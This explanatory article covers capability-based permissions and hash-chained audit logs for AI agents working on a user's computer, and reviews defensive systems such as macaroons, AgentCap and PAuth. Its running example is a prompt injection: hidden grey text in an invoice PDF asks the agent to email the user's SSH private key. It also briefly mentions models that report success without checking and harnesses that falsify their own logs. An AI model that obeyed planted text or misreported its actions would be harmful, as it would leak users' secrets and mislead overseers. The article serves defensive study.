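# Capability-based permissions and hash-chained audit logs for AI agents that act on a user's machine

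## How an AI agent acts on a user's machine

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions to carry out a task, together with the software that runs it. Many agents work on people's own computers, where they read and write files, run commands and, in some cases, move the mouse and type. Computer security offers two controls for these agents, permissions and logs. Permissions limit what an agent can do. In one strict form, the agent is given capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name an object and the operations allowed on it. Logs provide evidence of what the agent did, and a hash-chained log links each entry to the one before it so that later changes can be detected. How well either control works depends a good deal on where it sits between the model's output and the operating system.

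For example, a user might have a folder called `invoices`, full of scanned PDFs with uninformative names, and ask an agent to sort them by supplier and email the September bill from Brandt to the user's accountant. Another PDF in the folder came from a stranger. Near the foot of the page, in pale grey type, it contains a request that whoever processes the document send the file `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, from the user's home folder, to an outside address. That file, which the agent doesn't need for the task, holds a private key that lets anyone who has it log in to remote servers as the user.

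### From the model's output to the operating system

The model takes in text and images and outputs text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". A program called the harness runs the model, executes the operations the model requests, and usually writes the log. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" for the layer around the model that provides its tools and manages the text it receives. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses for agents that work from the user's terminal.

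The harness begins the errand by assembling a prompt. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes Codex's prompt as a list of items: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note of the current folder, and then the user's message. Each tool definition gives a name, a description and the arguments the tool takes. The harness sends all this to the model, often on a provider's servers, and receives either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for a named operation with arguments. To read one invoice, the model might emit something like this:

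`{"name": "read_file", "input": {"path": "invoices/scan_014.pdf"}}`

Nothing has happened on the disk when the harness receives the model's request. The harness parses the request, looks up the tool's name, and applies any permission check it has, such as a fixed rule or a question to the user. It then runs its own code for `read_file`, which makes a system call, the usual way for a program to request a service from the operating system. The operating system checks whether the harness's account may read the file. This check depends only on the account and the file, not on the user's wording or the model's reasons for the request.

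The file's contents return to the model through the harness, which appends the tool call and its result to the list and sends the whole list to the model again. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call. In Bolin's example, a shell call for `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the text of that file both become part of the next prompt. An agent can make hundreds of such calls in response to one message, so even sorting invoices may leave a long trail of calls.

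Some tools do not run on the user's machine. Anthropic's servers can run a web search, for example, and send the harness a report of what ran and what it returned, so a local log of that step is a copy of Anthropic's report.

For everything else, the harness handles both the request and the result, so it is the obvious place to write the log. Anthropic says Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file in the user's home folder as it works. The file lets a user rewind or resume a session, and its protection suits that purpose. According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, the transcripts are unencrypted and protected only by operating-system file permissions. The harness deletes most of them after 30 days by default, and a setting stops it from writing them at all. Any secret that a tool reads also goes into the transcript, so an agent that opened `id_ed25519` would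 leave a copy of the key in its log.

All of that is acceptable in a convenience feature, but it becomes a problem when somebody wants to use the file as evidence. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an operating system, which keeps an audit trail that the audited program cannot change, with an agent, which writes its own.

### Tool calls, shell commands and the screen

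Suppose the model's next step is to move `scan_014.pdf` into a subfolder called `Brandt`. It could do this in three ways, which give the harness very different amounts of information.

With a structured tool, the model emits a call to `move_file` with a source and a destination. The code behind that name does one thing, and a check can compare both paths with the `invoices` folder before the file moves. Tools can also come from programs outside the harness, which connect to the agent through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool that sends the email might well come from such a program. Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox MCP tools (confine them to a restricted environment), so they have to enforce their own limits.

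With a shell command, the model emits `mv invoices/scan_014.pdf invoices/Brandt/`. This also reaches the harness as a tool call, but its argument is written in a general-purpose command language, so the same tool would accept a command that deletes the folder or uploads it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's reach as "Any command you could run". OpenAI's *Local shell*, which documents the same arrangement for developers who build their own harness, warns that arbitrary commands can be dangerous and advises developers to sandbox execution or apply strict allow and deny lists. If the model writes a script that sorts all the invoices and then runs it, the harness handles one command and whatever text the script prints, but not the individual moves, which happen between the script and the operating system.

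An agent can also act through the screen. To move the invoice, the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns a drag from one point to another, with each point given as a pair of pixel coordinates. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 such operations, including clicks, scrolling and typing, and leaves the developer's application to carry them out on the display. The model can also return several at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot, for the application to run in order. A log of these operations records the invoice's move as a drag with four coordinates. Only the screenshot, if the harness kept it, shows whether those coordinates fell on a PDF icon or a Send button. This is part of why *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes brittle.

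Harnesses may offer all three means together. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives an order of preference for Claude Code: an MCP tool if there is one, then the shell, then a browser extension, and the screen only for applications that nothing else can reach. The means overlap, because an agent that can click and type freely in a terminal window can run shell commands even if it has no shell tool. The same guide describes a warning, shown before a user approves screen control of a terminal application, that this amounts to shell access.

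### Why the agent has the user's rights

Windows, macOS and Linux attach an account to every running program. A program that a user starts normally runs under that user's account, and so do any programs it starts. File permissions determine whether the account may read or change a given file. This suits a text editor, which most people expect to open any file they could open themselves. The operating system treats a harness like any other program the user started.

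Authority of this kind is called ambient authority, which means a program can use rights simply because of the account it runs under, without presenting a specific grant. *TClone* (2026), a paper on agents that operate desktops, lists what these agents can typically reach, including browser cookies (which keep a user logged in to websites), keys for remote servers, access tokens for online services, and personal files. Commands also inherit the harness's environment variables, which are named values that often include passwords and keys. The errand needs one folder and one outgoing email, but the account can also open the key file, the tax returns and the harness's own transcript.

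*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into parts, among them the prompt builder, the reply parser, the tool dispatcher and the permission check. Every part, including the permission check, runs with the same rights as the whole agent, so no internal barrier contains a fault in any of them.

An agent running under an ordinary user account cannot rewrite the operating system or open other people's private files. Those limits give little protection on a personal machine, where most of what a thief would want belongs to that one account. Li and colleagues compare the agent's access to running at "ring 0", the processor mode reserved for the core of an operating system, though the comparison is an overstatement if taken literally.

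By default, the operating system gives an agent the same permissions as the user's account, but a product can narrow them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex runs local commands in a constrained environment unless the user chooses full access. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands. Anthropic warns that without it, the boundary around the working folder is a permission prompt, and a command the user approves can write anywhere the account can. On macOS, before Claude Code can control the screen, the user must also grant it one permission to click and type and another to record the screen.

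### Planted text and other sources of trouble

When the agent reads the stranger's invoice, the invoice's text goes into the prompt as a tool result, in the same list as the user's request. If the model then follows the grey sentence as an instruction, this is prompt injection, which means that the model obeys text planted in material the agent reads. The model calls a tool to read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, and the operating system permits it because the file belongs to the user. The model then calls the mail tool, which sends an email from the user's address. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the same sequence with instructions hidden in a software project's README file, and stresses that the attacker exploits no software vulnerability at any point.

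Developers try to make models ignore commands that did not come from the user. The items in a Codex prompt carry roles that indicate how much weight to give their contents, and Anthropic trains its models to resist injected commands and scans screenshots for them. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands found in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model cannot tell its inputs apart. That probably overstates the problem, but a model that only tends to tell them apart does not protect a private key as well as an enforced boundary would.

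Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent is useful partly because it takes direction from what it reads. It learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and it may find halfway through a task that the job involves a second document. An invoice might include the line "quote reference 2207 in all correspondence", and the user would presumably want the agent to comply. On their account, such a line differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. A filter that detects only instructions would catch both the invoice line and the attack.

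Planted text is only one way for the errand to go wrong. Four sources of trouble matter for permissions and logs:

1. Planted text. Somebody outside puts an instruction into material the agent will read, as the stranger did.
2. A model that errs or exceeds its task. There is no attacker here. The model might give two invoices the same name, so that the second overwrites the first, or send the accountant the whole folder. It may also report success without having checked; Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked.
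3. Another program running with the user's rights. A malicious package that the user installed last month can read the key without any help from the agent. It can also edit the agent's settings and its transcript.
4. A harness or operator that writes a false log. The operator is whoever runs the agent, which may be the user or a company. *Hearsay* (2026) examines harnesses that leave entries out of their own records or make them up.

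Planted text and model error can leave the harness working normally, so the log may accurately record the theft of a key. A hostile program can alter an accurate log after the harness writes it. If the harness itself writes false entries, checking the log for later changes will not reveal them.

### Limits beforehand, evidence afterwards

Permissions restrict what an agent can do. If it cannot open `~/.ssh`, it cannot send the key, whether it would have done so because of the grey sentence or because the model was confused, and nobody has to diagnose the cause in time. Logs provide evidence after the agent has acted. They cannot undo a sent email, but they can help the user find out that the key was sent and that the servers that accept it need a new one.

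A log can serve as evidence only if a reader can tell whether it has changed. One way to check is with a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in an invoice amount produces a hash that looks entirely different, and finding different data with the same hash is infeasible. A user who saved a log's hash on Monday can therefore check on Friday whether the log has changed. However, computing a hash requires no secret, so a program that edits the log can also compute a hash for the edited version. The check is useful only if that program cannot alter the hash saved on Monday.

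A digital signature adds the secret, in the form of a private key. The signer uses this key to produce signatures, and anybody can check them with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this data. On the user's machine, other programs may have that access too, because a signing key in the home folder is as exposed as the SSH key `id_ed25519`. A valid signature also does not show that the data is true, since a harness that holds the key can sign an invented entry.

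## What a capability is and how it differs from a user's permissions

The agent on the invoice errand can open `id_ed25519` because the user can. Removing the account's access to the file would break the user's logins, so any useful limit has to apply to something narrower than the account. With capabilities, a program's authority depends on the references it holds, regardless of who started it.

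### The original definition

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) describes a design for computers that run many people's programs at once. In *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of his history of the field, Levy credits Dennis and Van Horn with the word "capability", which appeared in print in 1966. In their design, every computation has a list of capabilities, called a C-list. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it: R for reading, RW for reading and writing, or X for executing it as a program. The entry also records whether the computation owns the object. An owner may delete the object or let other computations use it.

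The supervisor (roughly, the core of the operating system) keeps the list, and a program refers to an entry by its number. If a program's list has six entries and it asks for number seven, it gets nothing. "Unforgeable" here means that a program can't reach objects outside its list by making up numbers.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may use the object named in it. The paper is also the usual reference for least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its present task requires, and complete mediation, the principle that every access by any route must pass a check. A C-list can serve both principles, but only if the program has no other way to reach anything. If the program can also open any file by its path, a short C-list does little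 to limit what it can do.

### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story about a lost billing file. In 1988 Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It went like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
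2. The company altered the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, and to write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, it gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
3. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information.
4. A user who had learned the name ran the compiler and gave `(SYSX)BILL` as the file for the debugging output.
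5. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which found the license and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, but it could not specify which to use for a given file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The term now covers any program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

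Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that directory didn't exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the license, and finding the problem in advance would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

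Tymshare tried a more general approach, a system call that let a program "switch hats" and state whose authority it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files also needed protecting. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT and use it for statistics. The user would supply a reference to a file for debugging output, and could only do so for a file they were able to write. The compiler would never turn a name into a file, so `(SYSX)BILL` would be a string that carried no authority. Hardy adds that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, though he was then senior architect at a company that offered a capability system.

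### Access lists compared with capabilities

An access control list is attached to an object and names the accounts that may use it. When a program requests the object, the operating system checks the list for the account the program is running under. A capability system instead checks the reference that the program presents, and it need not check the account.

In a table with accounts down the side, files across the top and permitted operations in the cells, each column is a file's access list and each row is an account's C-list. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the idea that the two are just the same information stored in different ways, which it calls the Equivalence Myth. It argues that the table shows permissions at one moment and leaves out how programs refer to files and how the cells change.

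Under access lists, a program identifies a file separately from the authority to open it, usually by a path. Anybody can write down a path, and the path itself carries no authority. The Unix call `open()`, for example, takes a path and no credential, and either succeeds or fails. Miller and colleagues compare this kind of ambient authority to a door that opens by itself for the right person. A capability both identifies the file and authorizes access to it, so a program cannot take a file's name from one party and open the file with another party's rights unless it already holds its own reference.

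Access lists and capability systems also differ in what they count as a user. Somebody has to keep an access list up to date, so in practice it names accounts, which change slowly. Capability systems can give each running copy of a program its own authority. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, points out that this matters for agents because an agent may exist for only a few seconds, and nobody wants to edit access lists that often.

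One advantage of access lists is that an administrator can find out who can open a file by reading the file's list. With capabilities, the administrator would have to check every program that might hold a reference to the file.

### The invoice errand with a path and with a handle

Suppose first that the harness has a `read_file` tool that accepts any path. The stranger's grey sentence can then get the agent to read the private key, much as Hardy's user got the compiler to overwrite the billing file. The stranger chooses the file, but the tool reads it with the user's authority because it cannot separate the two. If anything, the agent is easier to exploit than the compiler, since Hardy's user had to be able to run the compiler, whereas the stranger only had to send an invoice.

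Now suppose the user picks the `invoices` folder when starting the errand, and the tool gets a handle to only that folder. A handle is a reference, held for the program by the operating system, that the program uses in place of a full path. When the model requests `scan_014.pdf` from the folder, the tool opens it. The grey sentence may mislead the model as much as before, and the model can still output `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, but the tool has no handle that lets it open that file.

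The harness holds the handle, and the model only produces text such as "folder 1". The harness matches that label to the handle, much as the supervisor matched numbers to entries in a C-list. If the model invents a label with no matching handle, such as "folder 2", it gets no access.

Two conditions have to hold, and ordinary software often fails both. First, the handle must give access only to what is inside the folder. On a standard Linux system, a program can open a file relative to a folder handle and use `..` in the name to reach files outside the folder, so `../.ssh/id_ed25519` would work unless something blocks it. Second, the tool must run without the user's ambient authority. If its process can still call `open()` on any path, using the handle is only a convention, which a bug or a malicious package can bypass.

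### Attenuation, delegation and revocation

Suppose the agent passes the scanned PDFs to a separate program that extracts their text. The program needs to read the invoices but not to rename or delete them. The harness can derive a read-only handle from its handle to `invoices`, or one that covers a single file for ten minutes. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation, and passing a capability to another program is called delegation. Together, they allow each step of a task to have less authority than the one before, without anyone creating an account for the text extractor.

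Bucci and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation, in which one party lends another its own credential. Their example is a night club that admits people by secret code. If you tell a friend your code, the club can't tell the two of you apart, and you can't cut off your friend without changing your own code. An agent running under the user's account is in the friend's position. With delegation, the user could cancel the agent's access separately, and a log could record each use of it as the agent's.

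Bucci and colleagues think that forbidding the agent to delegate its permissions further backfires. A program that cannot pass on a narrow permission can still pass on the secret behind it, or carry out requests on another program's behalf, and in both cases the audit trail no longer shows who was responsible.

Capabilities can be revoked, though revoking access is harder than granting it. Only the holder can remove a reference from the holder's list, so a common objection is that nobody else can revoke a capability. Miller and colleagues agree that only the holder can remove the reference, but they describe a way for someone else to disable it. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol (in their examples, a name can stand for a program or a resource). She creates a small forwarding object that passes Bob's requests to Carol, and gives Bob a reference to the forwarder. Alice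 keeps a second reference that lets her stop the forwarding. When she does, Bob's capability stays in his list but no longer gives him access to Carol. If Bob has passed his reference to Ted, Ted loses access too.

This works, and Miller and colleagues trace it to a description by Redell in 1974. But Alice has to set up the forwarder before she gives Bob access to Carol, because she can't insert one after handing him a direct reference. Revocation also doesn't recover data that has already passed through the forwarder. If a user cancels an agent's access to a folder, anything already copied from it into the prompt stays there.

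### References that the operating system guards

Many programs already use something close to a capability. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel returns a small number called a file descriptor, an index into a table the kernel keeps for that process. The table entry records the open file and whether the program may read it, write it or both. Shapiro (2004), in lecture slides, lists file descriptors as an everyday example of capabilities. Miller and colleagues say they are "nearly, but not quite" capabilities, because access lists control the channels through which programs pass descriptors to each other. A larger problem is that a Unix program can get new descriptors at any time by naming a path.

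Capsicum, a facility in the FreeBSD operating system, addresses that problem with a capability mode. A program that enters it can no longer open files by their ordinary paths and has to work from the descriptors it holds. With WASI, an interface for programs compiled to the portable WebAssembly format, the host program opens certain folders in advance, and the compiled program can reach files only through them. seL4, a small operating-system kernel, goes furthest by requiring a program to have capabilities to use memory, run other programs or communicate with them. Common desktop systems have other mechanisms for confining an agent, which rely more on restricting paths and system calls.

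Agent products often use "capability" for a switch that turns on, say, web access or shell commands for a whole session. This usage has a precedent in "POSIX capabilities", a fixed set of flags that divide up an administrator's powers. One flag, as Miller and colleagues note, lets a program change the owner of any file on the system. None of the flags can refer to the `invoices` folder. A switch of this kind may be a good control, but it does not identify an object, and a program cannot derive a narrower version of it for one file.

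### Signed tokens and macaroons

A file descriptor works only on its own machine. A mail service on the internet can give an agent limited access by issuing a token, a string of data that the agent's software presents with each request. The string might be random, with the permissions stored at the service, or it might contain the permissions in signed form. Karp and Miller (2026) note in *Comparing capability systems* that the holder of a random token gets a weaker one by exchanging it at the service. Other designs let the holder make the weaker token without contacting the service.

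Macaroons are one such design. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, most of them at Google, built them from a keyed hash called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and returns a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. Suppose the mail service has a secret key $K$ and issues a token with the identifier $id$. It computes a seal:

$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id)$

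The token consists of $id$ and $s_0$. Anyone who holds it can add a restriction, which the paper calls a caveat, by using the current seal as the key for the next one:

$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, \text{"recipient = the accountant"})$

$s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, \text{"time before 18:00"})$

The restricted token contains $id$, both restrictions in plain text, and only the last seal, $s_2$. The user's software can create this token without contacting the mail service. When a request arrives with the token, the service starts from $K$, recomputes the chain over the identifier and the restrictions, and compares the result with the seal it received. It then checks each restriction against the request, including the actual recipient and the time.

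An agent that holds this token can add a further restriction, using $s_2$ as the key. To remove the time limit, it would need $s_1$, which is infeasible to compute from $s_2$. If it changes the recipient in the text, the service computes a different final seal and rejects the request. This protection depends on the agent never having had the earlier token, because anyone who holds $s_0$ can start again without any restrictions.

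A restriction can also require evidence from another program, such as one on the user's phone that confirms the user approved this email. Whoever adds the restriction creates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the macaroon, one for the approving program and one for the mail service. The approving program checks the condition and issues a second macaroon sealed with that key. The mail service can check the seal without any contact with the approving program. Before sending both macaroons, the client binds the second to the first so that a dishonest service can't reuse the approval elsewhere.

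For revocation, the paper relies mainly on expiry. Macaroons take so little computation to make that one can last only seconds. A restriction can also require a fresh answer from a service that tracks cancelled tokens. Birgisson and colleagues claim no real advantage over older certificate systems except efficiency and ease of adoption. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because the key used to check a seal can also be used to make one. Madden (2024), in a talk on using macaroons in practice, adds that they have no standard. Restrictions also have to concern things the service can observe, such as a recipient or a time. The service cannot evaluate "only if this helps with the invoices".

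### Whether a capability can be confined

According to Miller and colleagues, the belief that nothing stops capabilities from spreading between programs goes back to a 1984 argument by Boebert. It concerns a system with two levels of secrecy, High and Low, in which information must not flow from High to Low. Bob works at the High level and may read High and Low files but write only to High ones. Alice works at the Low level and has a capability to write to a Low file. She stores that capability in the Low file as if it were data. Bob reads the file, picks up the capability, and can now use it to copy High secrets into the Low file.

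The attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. In most capability systems they can't, because the kernel or the language runtime keeps the two apart and treats reading a capability as a different operation from reading data. If Bob can read data from the Low file but not capabilities, the attack fails. In these systems Alice can pass something to Bob only if she already holds a reference to him, so one can confine a group of programs by giving them no references that lead outside the group. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that analysts arrived at the supposed proofs of impossibility because they considered only how the pattern of access rights changes and missed the limits that programs themselves can impose.

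This reply is convincing for handles, but much less so for tokens, which are data. Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's result holds wherever a system cannot distinguish passing data from passing a capability, although they add that designers of token-like systems have found ways around it. An agent makes the problem worse, because anything in its prompt may come out in its output. If the mail token is in the prompt, an attacker can use a planted sentence to ask for it. Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents can keep secrets at all, and describe a proposal by Alan Karp in which a separate, conventional program keeps the secrets and the agent has to ask it to use them. A harness can do something similar by attaching the token after the model has produced its tool call.

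Peter Gutmann, a security researcher whom Meijer (2015) quotes in a mailing-list reply, didn't accept the paper's rebuttal of the myths. He complained that it chose its examples carefully and offered theoretical solutions that might not work in practice. That seems too harsh on confinement, since the paper names working systems that achieved it, such as Hardy's KeyKOS. But he has a point about what protects an ordinary laptop, where programs have ambient authority by default and the proofs about pure capability systems don't apply.

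### A model that properly holds both rights

So far the agent has not needed the secret. Suppose the user also asks it to send the accountant the tax number stored in `registration.txt` and to write to any supplier whose invoice is missing a page. The task now requires a handle to that one file and a token for mailing the accountant and the suppliers, so the agent has both. The stranger, who is on the list of suppliers this time, sends an invoice that lacks its second page and includes a line asking for the customer's tax number in any correspondence. The agent reads the file and mails the number to the stranger, and every check passes because the agent is allowed to do both.

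Hardy's fix does not work for an AI agent. In his compiler, a programmer had decided in advance which reference to use for statistics and which for debugging output. A model chooses a reference at each step, based on text that includes the stranger's. The stranger therefore needs no authority of his own, because his text can lead the model to use a reference the agent already holds.

Capabilities can keep the two rights separate. Bob was under the same rule, with `registration.txt` as the High file and the suppliers' mail as the Low one. One agent could read the tax number and write only to the accountant, while another could write to suppliers but have no access to the file. The agents must also be unable to pass text to each other, or the first could pass on the number. Bucci and colleagues describe a related restriction, in which a task starts with a fixed set of permissions and cannot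 combine them with others it picks up along the way. They want this to add friction rather than ban such combinations outright, since people often combine permissions on purpose, and they admit that a program can get around it by having another program make the request.

Splitting the work fails when a single job needs both rights. Some suppliers need a customer's tax number to issue a correct invoice, and a user might want the agent to provide it when asked. An honest request and a dishonest one then use the same file, the same mail token and possibly the same words. Telling them apart takes information that neither reference contains, such as where the request came from, whether the supplier has a reason to ask, or whether the user would approve.

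## Limiting each tool call to the task

A check is more likely to distinguish an honest supplier's request from the stranger's if it also covers the user's task, the arguments in the call, and where each argument came from. Several recent systems run such a check on every tool call before it reaches the tool.

### Why exposing a tool does not authorize a call

If the harness for the invoice errand offers the model only `read_file`, `move_file` and `send_email`, the model has no shell, which removes many ways to do harm. But it can still follow the instruction in the stranger's grey sentence using only `read_file` and `send_email`.

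Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks treat the choice of which tools to give a model as if it also settled how the model may use them. He calls this choice "capability gating", although it involves no capabilities in the strict sense. He finds that the frameworks lack per-call authorization, a decision on whether a particular call, with its specific values, may run in the current session. Checking the type of each argument is not a substitute, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as the right one.

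Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All of them limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks the argument values against a policy before running the tool. Stripe's toolkit restricts the kinds of action and the scope of the access key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add the check themselves, so the finding is about defaults, and he doesn't present it as a software vulnerability.

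He also gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the call went through on a mock payment system. His own checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had written. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 evasions in a prepared set and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model, which had 40 attempts and received the reasons for each refusal. These are small tests by the tool's author, but they did reveal a flaw in an earlier version, which let an amount of "not a number" pass the spending limit.

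Planted text that changes the account in the model's call still can't change the operator's list, so Mellafe Zuvic rules out taking any part of the policy from a model's output, even a policy prepared in advance. *APEX* (2026) applies a similar idea to add-ons that appear during a task. The system registers a planted add-on like any other but gives it no authority, because authority comes only from a contract derived from the user's task, which doesn't mention the add-on.

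### AgentCap's token and its checks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a short-lived signed token for each call it authorizes. The model proposes a call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A wrapper around the tools sends the request to a policy engine, which is ordinary software that applies written rules. The engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

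1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent for earlier anomalies.
2. The policy's catalogue contains the requested permission.
3. Every protected argument has an acceptable source.
4. The policy lists the declared intent for this permission.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens, from the same session, for any permissions that this one depends on.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds in the session.

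The token has an identifier and specifies the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the declared intent. It also states when it was issued, when it expires and its budget, the number of calls it allows. The remaining fields record the basis for the decision: the trust score at the time, the prerequisites, the groups used for forbidden combinations, and a reference to an entry in the audit log.

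A separate program, the gateway, checks the token just before the tool runs. It verifies the signature and confirms that the token hasn't expired or been revoked and has calls left. It also compares the token's agent, action and resource with those in the request. Anyone with the engine's public key can verify the signature, unlike a macaroon, which only the issuer can verify. Because the gateway checks which agent presents the token, a copy leaked from a prompt is less useful to a thief than a token that works for any holder.

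In AgentCap's policy language, a grant for the email to the accountant might look like this:

```
grant email_bill {
  action: write
  resource: "mail/outgoing"
  intent: [send_bill_to_accountant]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_invoice]
  ttl: 60s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [outside_mail]
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

A token under this grant lasts 60 seconds and covers one email, so a second email has to pass the seven conditions again. The agent must already hold a token for reading an invoice. The `deny_groups` line puts the permission in a group, and another rule could forbid the agent from holding anything in that group together with access to private files. The last line marks the recipient as an argument whose source matters.

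The grant does not mention the accountant's address or the September bill, or limit the attachment. If `send_email` accepts any path as an attachment and runs with the user's rights, the model could still attach `id_ed25519`, though only to a message for an acceptable recipient. The declared intent is also a weak control because the model supplies it. A model that follows the grey sentence can declare `send_bill_to_accountant` just as easily as one that does not. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and claim only that the intent ties a token to one approved purpose.

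An agent may delegate a token to another agent in the same session. If the parent token has action $a$, resource $r$, budget $b$, expiry $e$ and remaining delegation depth $d$, the child token must satisfy

$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$

For example, an agent with 20 reads of the `invoices` folder, ten minutes left and a depth of 2 could give a text-extracting agent five reads for two minutes at depth 1. That agent could delegate once more, at depth 0, which allows no further delegation. Each delegating agent signs its own step. The gateway checks every signature and every revocation back to the engine's original token, so revoking a parent also disables its children. The resource has to stay the same, so an agent with access to the folder can't delegate access to a single invoice. *Agent libOS* (2026) has a more general rule, under which delegation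 may keep or narrow a grant but never widen it.

The trust score is meant to contain an agent that keeps probing for gaps. It starts at 0.8 by default. A normal outcome raises it by 1% of its distance from 1, and a refusal or an anomalous result cuts it by 30%. With the default thresholds, the agent loses write access after the second anomaly and all access after the third. An attacker could also use this to obstruct the agent. The grant above has the same threshold as the paper's sample grant for sending money. Under that threshold, one refused call would lower the score to 0.56 and block the accountant's email until 79 normal outcomes had restored the score. Legitimate requests always went through in the 23 settings that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried, so those requests presumably had lower thresholds or came before the anomalies.

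### Where an argument came from

Argument provenance is a record of which sources supplied a value in a tool call. Whoever writes an AgentCap policy marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request and chosen fields in an application, and marks free text from documents and tool results as untrusted. As the agent works, AgentCap records the values each source provides. It refuses a call if only untrusted sources provided the value of a protected argument.

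On the errand, the user wrote "my accountant" without an address, so the policy has to treat the email field in the user's contacts as trusted. When the model calls `send_email` with the accountant's address, AgentCap finds the address in the contacts and accepts the recipient. The address in the grey sentence appears only in the stranger's PDF, so AgentCap refuses it, whatever effect the sentence had on the model. If Brandt's address appears in both an invoice and the contacts, the agent can still write to it.

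The same rule will sometimes block a call that the user wants. Suppose Brandt's invoice is missing a page and gives a new address for queries, and the user asks the agent to email Brandt. The new address appears only in the invoice, so the rule blocks the email.

It also fails to stop a stranger on the supplier list from stealing the tax number. His address comes from a trusted source, and the model writes the message body that contains the number. A rule against combining the two permissions would also block honest suppliers, as would splitting the work between two agents.

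Trusted sources need protection from the agent itself. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) considers a system that allows a payment or an email only after confirming some fact, such as the recipient's identity. If the system accepts the body of an email as confirmation, planted text can forge the authorization. A contacts list has the same weakness if the agent may add addresses it finds in invoices.

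*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test called PAuth. OAuth, the usual standard for giving applications limited access to online accounts, lets a user permit transfers in general, but not a specific transfer such as $100 to Bob. Finer permissions don't solve this, because the right value may not exist until the task is under way. The paper's example is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase uses a language model to translate the task into the call it should expect, a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it returns, together with a description of how it produced the value, so the agent can't substitute another number. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts only a payment of $100 to Citi.

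AgentCap would accept any recipient that a trusted source supports, even if the task called for a different one, while PAuth accepts only the value that the task leads to. In tests, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. Those tasks were clear, and the design assumes that the user's wording is unambiguous and that each service's model translates it correctly. The user decides what to do about any call outside the expected plan.

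### Where the rules come from

People write AgentCap's policies by hand and can easily make mistakes. In an eight-permission policy for customer service, AgentCap's analysis tool found that no agent could obtain the permission to delete a customer, because that permission's prerequisites conflicted with a forbidden combination.

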